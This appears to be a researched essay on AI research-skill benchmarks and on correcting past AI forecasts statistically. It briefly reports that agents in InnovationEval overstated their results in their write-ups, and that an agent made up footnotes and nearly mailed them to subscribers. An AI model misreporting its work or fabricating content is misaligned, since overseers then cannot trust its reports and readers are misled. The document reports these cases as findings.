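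But the tests also measure different abilities. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an article on the forum LessWrong, divides taste into choosing a problem and choosing how to approach it. TasteVal covers only the second, because the problem is given. The researchers in TASTE rated whole proposals, including the choice of problem. Either difference could explain why models did well on one test and badly on the other, and finding out which does would require changing only one at a time.

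Jaffe and Sherburn came close to testing the first difference. They repeated four of their tasks without telling the Researcher how it would be scored or showing it any scores. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, chance could account for either drop. The experts still had their scores, so the comparison is unfair to the models. The experiment suggests that models do worse without a quick way to check their work, but people's performance might fall just as much.

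A test from political science addresses the second difference. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a question and a design for answering it. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which, and judged the question and the design separately. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Nearly every model released in 2026 produced designs that beat his more often than not, but those models' questions still mostly lost to his.

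Experts judged both halves of this test, and the models did well at planning how to study a problem but poorly at choosing one. Choosing a problem does seem harder for them, since the reliance on expert opinion can't by itself explain the difference. But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the models lack a sense of what matters or whether political scientists have no shared standard for them to learn. They also suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person thought of it, in which case no improvement in AI would close the gap.

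Comparing proposed research with what researchers later do is one way to assess it without relying on opinion. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This comparison measures agreement with what researchers chose to do, not whether the ideas were worth pursuing, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had in 2026 would score badly.

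The weakness may not last if companies can train models on tests like these. But in the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers doubted that skill at one hard-to-check kind of research would carry over to others. They thought models would already be much stronger if it carried over easily.

### Inventing a method

AI has done worse on tests of whole research projects than on TasteVal. Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a problem that human researchers recently solved with a new training method, and checks whether the agents can find an equally good method without having seen the paper. The researchers' method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the SDPO gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

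The result is evidence against the idea that a machine only needs an easy way to check its work. Agents can measure the gain from a training method themselves, yet they still fell far short. TasteVal offered a similar measure, and the best model beat the experts. The difference is probably how new the answer has to be, because agents can use a score to compare ideas only after someone has thought of them. Combining published methods was enough to do well in TasteVal, whereas SDPO was a new method.

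The comparison is also harder on the agents than it seems. SDPO is one success out of all the methods people tried in the same period, and journals and conferences seldom publish the failures. If Epoch AI had hired a few experts, given them the same problem and budget and kept them from reading the paper, most might not have found SDPO either. TasteVal included a human group of this kind. InnovationEval did not, so its 15% and 2% measure the agents against a published success rather than a typical researcher.

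The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is the same kind of problem as the confident errors that AISI listed under reliability. It matters more than usual here because a laboratory that ran a thousand such agents would need people to check every claim of success, and would lose much of the time the agents had saved.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had no score to optimize, and the researchers who had posed the two questions rejected both results. Their verdict is an expert opinion, like the labels in TASTE, and people who have spent months on a question may want it answered in their own way. But they knew the subject better than any outside grader could, and they could examine a complete project rather than a page of plans. Together, the studies cover three research problems, which are enough to show that agents can't yet be relied on for such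 work but too few to estimate how often they would succeed.

### Having a skill and teaching it

Laboratory work depends on manual skills that written instructions convey badly, so a beginner with a perfect protocol may still fail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

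The trial tested whether a model can give a person a skill by advising them, not whether AI has tacit skill itself. A machine can have a skill without being able to teach it. The neural network that read cheques for banks in the 1990s could not have taught a clerk to decipher handwriting, and the Riemann proof passes the software check although mathematicians learn very little from it. It is also possible to teach a skill without having it. A language model can explain how to fold a shirt although it has never held one, and many good coaches can't do what their athletes do.

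Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell applies to teaching at least as much as to doing. If nobody can put a manual skill into words, a model trained on people's words will have little to teach that a good handbook lacks. That would explain the trial's result, which should then change slowly even as models improve at other things. Alternatively, the novices' main difficulty may have been one that words can fix, but the models of mid-2025 gave poor advice or the novices asked poor questions. In that case, later models would do better. The result alone does not distinguish between these explanations, and "no significant difference" does not rule out an effect too small to detect with 153 people.

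A forecaster should therefore score a machine's ability to do laboratory bench work separately from a chatbot's ability to teach it to novices. A robot that did all the work at a bench would show that a machine had acquired the skill, but not whether novices can learn it from a chatbot. Likewise, the trial is no reason to forecast a later date for the robot.

### Reasons a task might stay hard

Today's claims about what AI will find hard mostly depend on one of four reasons, and each has a history.

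| Reason | Tasks that people now say are hard | Record of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can state the rules | Sensing which research questions matter; writing well | Failed for reading cheques, translation and driving |
| Nobody can check the result cheaply | Judging proposals; strategic decisions with slow results | Failed for translation and school essays; has held better for open-ended research |
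| There is too little data | Learning the habits of one workplace; rare languages | Usually held until someone collected the data or found a substitute |
| The machine has no body | Bench work in a laboratory; assembling furniture | Failed as a claim about thinking; holds for most physical work |

The argument that a task can't be automated because nobody can state its rules has the worst record. Levy and Murnane relied mainly on it for the left turn, and Frey and Osborne for creative work, but trained systems didn't need stated rules in either case. TasteVal adds the design of experiments as another case. Machines may still be unable to learn taste, but the fact that nobody can define taste is weak evidence of this, because the same reasoning has failed so often.

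The lack of an easy way to check the work is a better reason, though people sometimes overstate it. Models learned to translate and to write essays by imitating examples, without anyone checking millions of attempts. Without a check, they can't easily get much better than their examples. But this limit doesn't explain the TASTE results, because most models scored near chance on pairs where the experts mostly agreed, so they had not even matched people. It doesn't explain the InnovationEval results either, because the agents there had a measure to work with and still fell short.

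A shortage of data is an obstacle, but often a temporary one. A robot trained on recordings from about 100 homes learned to tidy rooms it had never seen. In mathematics, systems produced their own data by attempting problems and having a checker test their work. Neither method is easy to apply to adaptability, because most of what a new employee learns in a particular office is known to the people there but rarely written down.

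Lacking a body limits what a machine can do, but the mathematics AI systems did in 2026 is strong evidence against Dreyfus's view that it would limit intelligence itself. A machine without a body is, by definition, unable to do physical tasks. Once engineers supply one, the remaining obstacle is usually a lack of data or the difficulty of making failures rare.

Some difficulties fit none of the four. The third job that Epoch AI's writer tried to hand over to AI in February was copying a finished article from a word processor to two websites, which takes about two hours. A novice could follow written steps for it, anyone can check the result, and it requires no physical work. Yet one agent could not copy and paste the text, and another made up the footnotes and hovered over the button that would have sent them to more than ten thousand subscribers. METR had found that the tasks AI could handle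 were 40 to 100 times shorter when they involved working visually on a screen. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of doing the job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

For writing the article in the first place, the writer gave even odds by late 2028 or early 2029. Part of the reason was that nobody can measure good prose, but another part was money. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 people in writing jobs at around $70,000:

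Software: 1.7 million × $133,000 ≈ $226 billion a year
Writing: 350,000 × $70,000 ≈ $25 billion a year

A company that must choose which of them to automate first has nine times as much to gain from software. Angry Birds may likewise have stayed unsolved because the large laboratories had lost interest in it. In both cases, a late date does not show that the task is hard for machines.

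## Whether past errors can correct present forecasts

Adjusting a forecast for past errors helps only if errors about that kind of task keep running in the same direction. Herbert Simon's date for computer chess was thirty years too early, but that error alone is not a reason to add years to the dates that AI researchers give today. If forecasts of household robots have nearly always been too early, the next one probably is too, and it makes sense to move it later. But if forecasts about mathematics were too early in the 1950s and too late in the 2010s, the record only justifies giving a wider range of dates, not moving the forecast earlier or later.

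### Bias and spread

To see which situation applies, one can divide the time each task took by the time the forecaster expected, and take the natural logarithm:

Log-ratio = ln(actual wait ÷ forecast wait)

Each forecast is scored by its log-ratio, the natural log of the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, with both waits measured from the day of the forecast. A task automated on time scores 0. One that takes twice as long as forecast scores +0.69 and one that takes half as long scores −0.69, so equal mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. The mean log-ratio is the bias. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, is the spread, which measures how unreliable the forecasts are.

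| Task | Forecast made | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating between major languages | 1954 | 5 | About 64 | +2.55 |
| Beating the world chess champion | 1957 | 10 | 40 | +1.39 |
| Driverless rides for the public | 2012 | 5 | 8 | +0.47 |
| Putnam competition | 2016 | 35 | 9.5 | −1.30 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2016 | 5.5 | More than 10.5 | More than +0.65 |
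| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | About 8.3 | 3 | −1.02 |

Using logarithms reduces the effect of disputed dates. If translation is dated from the free web services of about 2006 instead of the better systems of about 2018, the error shrinks by 12 years, but the log-ratio falls only to +2.34.

Two results indicate that AI completed the Putnam task in late 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. A few weeks later, Axiom's system solved every problem on a new exam. The survey asked when the task would be feasible, which could have been up to a year before a system did it, so the forecast error may be slightly larger than the table shows.

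The Olympiad forecast was a probability and has to be turned into a date. In 2022 the experts in the forecasting tournament gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard within about three years. If the yearly chance of success rises steadily from zero, the date of even odds follows:

Chance of no success after t years: e^(−at²)
At 3 years: e^(−9a) = 0.914, so a ≈ 0.01
Even odds: e^(−0.01t²) = 0.5, so t ≈ 8.3

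If the yearly chance were constant, the cumulative probability would reach 50% after 23 years and the log-ratio would be −2.04. The experts were too cautious under either assumption, but the size of their error depends heavily on which one is right.

With laundry entered at its minimum, the six log-ratios have a mean of +0.45 and a standard deviation of 1.45. That means the tasks typically took 1.6 times as long as forecast, give or take a factor of 4.3.

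It might seem natural to multiply new forecasts by 1.6. But a correction estimated from a few cases has an error of its own, and it can do more harm than good. The average squared error, in logarithms, is:

Without a correction: bias² + spread²
With a correction estimated from n cases: spread² + (spread² ÷ n)

The correction therefore helps only if the true bias is larger than the spread divided by the square root of the number of cases. With six cases the threshold is 1.45 ÷ √6 ≈ 0.59, and the estimated bias of 0.45 is below that. At the same bias and spread, a correction would need 11 cases to be justified. Those cases would also have to be independent, and the Putnam and Olympiad results are not, because both came from the same advances in training language models.

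Suppose a forecaster expects robots to assemble flat-pack furniture in eight years. On this record, she should keep eight years as her central estimate and give a range of about two to 34 years (8 ÷ 4.3 to 8 × 4.3), which would contain the actual date roughly two times in three. If comparable tasks had all taken between 1.7 and 1.9 times as long as forecast, she should instead move her estimate to about 14 years and could give a narrow range.

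The six cases illustrate the arithmetic, but they were hand-picked for being famous or surprising, so they prove nothing about AI forecasts in general. Leaving out the translation forecast lowers the mean from +0.45 to +0.04. The two forecasts from the 1950s have a mean of +1.97, a factor of about seven, while the four made since 2012 have a mean of −0.30. A sceptic who applied the 1950s factor to the 2016 Putnam forecast would have changed it from 35 years to 250.

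### Tasks that are still unfinished

Laundry has no exact log-ratio yet. As of December 2026, robots are still slower than shop staff, so the wait exceeds 10.5 years by an unknown amount. The log-ratio will be +0.82 if robots meet the milestone at the end of 2028 and +1.29 if they meet it in mid-2036.

Leaving out unfinished tasks is the worst way to treat them, because they include the tasks that are running latest. Recording the minimum possible value as if it were the final one is better but still understates the bias. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They record only that these patients survived longer than a known time, and the same method works for unfinished tasks.

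This method can be applied to all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, which is a fairer sample because the researchers chose the tasks before anyone knew the outcomes. Levermore (2023) gives the median forecast for each task and a verdict on whether it was feasible after 5.5 years. Each verdict sets a limit on the log-ratio:

Python programs, forecast 10 years, done: below ln(5.5 ÷ 10) = −0.60
Angry Birds, forecast 4 years, not done: above ln(5.5 ÷ 4) = +0.32

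The bell curve that best fits all 32 verdicts, including those on the 22 unfinished tasks, has a bias of about +0.2 and a spread of about 1.3. This means that tasks typically took 1.2 times as long as forecast, give or take a factor of nearly four. The ten finished tasks alone have a mean of −0.26 or lower, which would suggest that the researchers had been too cautious.

Even with exact dates for every task, a correction would be worth making only if the bias were above 1.3 ÷ √32 ≈ 0.23. The survey is therefore not a good reason to shift all of today's forecast dates, but it is a reason to distrust narrow ranges. Its spread is close to that of the six famous cases, although the curve is a rough fit to only 32 yes-or-no verdicts from 2023.

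### Causes that are still at work

An overall bias near zero could result from two stable biases that cancel out, one for each kind of task. One can check by asking what caused the past errors and whether those causes still exist.

One possible cause of these errors is that people judge a task by how hard it feels. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop relied on this intuition, which made language look easy. Some seventy years later, in 2025, experts who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem pointed out that such a problem can take a mathematician's whole career. The same intuition made the Dartmouth forecast too early and the 2025 forecast too late.

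That suggests moving the forecast date later if the task feels easy and earlier if it feels hard. Five of the six cases in the table fit this rule, if translation counts as easy for people who speak both languages. Chess doesn't fit, because it feels hard but still came later than forecast.

Chance can also produce the same pattern. Each median in the 2016 survey came from about 22 people, so some dates were too late and others too early by chance. The latest dates will include many that were too late, and the soonest dates many that were too early, so tasks in the first group will tend to arrive earlier than forecast and tasks in the second group later. To show that felt difficulty matters, someone would have to ask one group of people how hard each task feels and another group to forecast the dates.

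Being misled by demonstrations is a better candidate for a stable error. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 article in *Fortune* on the "first-step fallacy", the belief that once a simple program works, a useful one will soon follow. The computer scientist Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. By the time he joined it a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

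IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) quotes Tony Zhao, who runs the robot maker Sunday, making the same complaint. He says viewers of a robot video rarely know how many attempts it took or what the test conditions were. Sunday wants companies to state which tasks a robot can do, where they tested it, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new place. Zhao stands to benefit from this standard, since Sunday believes its own robot already meets it for folding clothes.

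Epoch AI found that most demonstrations show robots tuned for particular tasks in particular settings, and that robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people. DeGeurin mentions Neo, a home robot that attempts chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it. Sunday's trial took place in 20 unfamiliar homes, but 周 reports that the company chose the households from its waiting list, so they were not a random sample.

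A good video makes a skill look closer to everyday use than it is, so forecasts based on demonstrations are nearly always too early. When a demonstration prompted a forecast about reliable use, this error is a reason to move the date later. It matters little for forecasts about mathematics, where software can check every line of a proof.

### Causes that have gone or changed

Early researchers were too optimistic partly because they expected to write down rules that nobody could state. Engineers now train systems instead, so that cause of error has mostly disappeared. Erdil thinks many forecasters now make the opposite mistake of expecting future systems to be better versions of present ones, and therefore predict advances later than they happen whenever a new method appears.

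Armstrong and colleagues propose testing whether a pattern is likely to continue by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. The direction of the 2016 forecast's error depended on one discovery. If developers had discovered how to train models on checked reasoning five years later than they did, AI would probably not have matched the best Putnam students by 2025, and the forecast would look much better.

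It is harder to imagine robots having folded laundry well by 2022, because several things were still missing. One was a large supply of recordings of people's hands, which the robotics company Sunday now collects with sensor gloves that cost about $200 each to make. The error about laundry therefore looks more durable than the error about mathematics, though a similar discovery in robotics could still reverse it.

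The evidence for early hype is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Only five of the 65 dated forecasts that Muehlhauser reviewed came from the first AI scientists, and since those five came from a few colleagues who shared their hopes, they amount to little more than one independent case. Contractors compiled the list for an institute co-founded by one of the other forecasters on it, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a different set.

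Selective examples and faulty memory also distort the record. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that people defend or dismiss long-range forecasting by listing a few forecasts that came true or a few that failed badly. Armstrong and colleagues say that forecasters misremember their past views as having been right, so only what they wrote at the time should count.

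Cautious forecasts are easy to forget even when they were good. In 1978 John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, reportedly said that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". That range extends a factor of ten either side of 50 years, a midpoint that falls in 2028. Given the spread of the six cases in the table, a range that wide would contain the actual date about nine times in ten, so McCarthy's answer was about as precise as the record justifies.

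Modern forecasters can also learn from their mistakes, because many state probabilities that someone later scores. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored a year of personal predictions about AI and got a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than chance. Brundage did best on familiar subjects and when there was a trend to extend, and worse after relying on a few optimistic experts or a vague sense that a field was "hot". This breakdown is more useful than a general correction because it shows which forecasts to trust less.

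If forecasters learn from past errors, correcting their new forecasts for those errors would count the correction twice. Zhang and colleagues found that by 2019 researchers had already moved their forecast date for the Putnam milestone 29 years earlier. But forecasters learn slowly when outcomes take decades to arrive. Sarma and colleagues conclude that still too few forecasts of artificial general intelligence have resolved to check their calibration. In the surveys they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier from one year's survey to the next.

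### Choosing the cases to compare

A forecaster who relies on a reference class instead of the details of the case is taking what psychologists call the outside view. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that this improves accuracy in at least some fields. They also observe that people who use it on AI rarely justify their choice of cases, except by saying that the cases seem similar.

The history of AI shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the Dartmouth organisers as taking an outside view. The organisers had solved many hard problems by building simple models and improving them, and language looked like another problem of that kind. Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, used the same method but chose earlier AI projects as his reference class, and he correctly predicted another round of disappointment.

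In a third approach, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability over twenty years, then assumed the same pace for the rest. According to Erdil, this put human-level AI a century or more away. AI Impacts included a version of the question in its 2016 survey because Hanson had found that it gave much later dates than asking people directly. The method uses a field's own past as the reference class, so its forecasts will be too late if progress speeds up.

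How easily a task can be codified does not predict the direction of the forecast errors in the table. Chess and competition mathematics both have explicit rules, but chess came later than forecast (log-ratio +1.39) and competition mathematics came earlier (−1.30). Whether a task requires a machine to act in the physical world is a better predictor, since driving and laundry both came late. But those are only two cases, and the driving forecasts came from companies with a commercial interest in the technology.

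A smaller class has more in common with the new task, but its errors must be more consistent to justify a correction. With a spread of 1.3, a class of four cases would justify a correction only if its bias exceeded 0.65, meaning that its tasks took nearly twice as long as forecast, or about half as long. A forecaster with only a few similar cases should therefore make a correction only when the error was large and she knows its cause.

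Research on expert judgement suggests that experts tend to do well when their tasks repeat, when they can divide a problem into parts and when they quickly find out whether they were right. Forecasting when AI will reach some level has almost none of these features. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts to build a simple model and basing the forecast on it, so that others can see and test its assumptions.

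Studies of long-range forecasting in general leave much unsettled. Muehlhauser looked for a large study of varied forecasts at least ten years ahead and found none without serious faults. Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 expected automation to advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear how many services count as "many" or what counts as a high-IQ machine. Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, and most studies didn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending a trend.

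The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-designed studies, but they mostly covered shorter periods. In the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters, most questions had answers within one to six months. An earlier project asked experts about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead, but when Tetlock reported the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy fell towards chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. A superforecaster's record is therefore good evidence that their forecasts a few months ahead are reliable, but much weaker evidence that their forecasts for 2040 are.

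### Discounting, abstaining and preparing

Muehlhauser studied the history of AI because some people argue that the field has been overhyped before, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic. The argument is reasonable for a company that shows a robot video and promises sales next year, because the cause of the earlier errors remains. It is much weaker for digital work, where the largest recent errors underestimated progress. Discounting today's forecasts because of past errors also ignores how much forecasters of the same period differed. Muehlhauser thinks that someone who had studied the question for under 15 hours in the 1960s, mostly by talking to optimists, could easily have believed Simon and Minsky, but that more than 40 hours would probably have led them to views closer to Claude Shannon's, which have held up well. Someone in 1965 could therefore have found the better forecast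 by reading more widely, without knowing any correction factor.

Muehlhauser declines to draw strong conclusions from the old forecasts because they are few and probably unrepresentative. His caution is justified for dates of human-level AI, which nearly all of them concern. The 2016 survey is a better source because it covers many separate tasks, but it does not justify shifting all present forecasts earlier or later either. Forecasters can still make new forecasts without applying a correction, and Muehlhauser's employer went on making numerical ones about its own grants so it could score them later.

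Arvind Narayanan goes further in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* and advises people to prepare for technology they know is coming instead of predicting breakthroughs. This advice is attractive if an honest forecast for a task ranges from two to 34 years. Governments, for example, could have used the many years of driverless-car testing to work out how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs.

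The advice depends on a long gap between a capability and its use. A robotaxi company has to buy cars and get permission for each new area, but a developer can release a new language model to millions of people on the day it is ready. Some preparations also take longer than the gap. A medical student who starts training as a radiologist cannot wait to see which scans software will be able to read a decade later, and so has to guess.

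Sarma and colleagues suggest a middle course for governments, which is to treat forecasts as scenarios and decide in advance which events should make them revise their plans. Defence planners similarly prepare for an invasion without first agreeing on its probability. One such event would be an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself. Governments would then not need an exact date, but they would have to define the trigger as carefully as any milestone. Planners could reasonably disagree about whether Claude's 11-day rewrite of the Bun program, with one engineer supervising, already counts.
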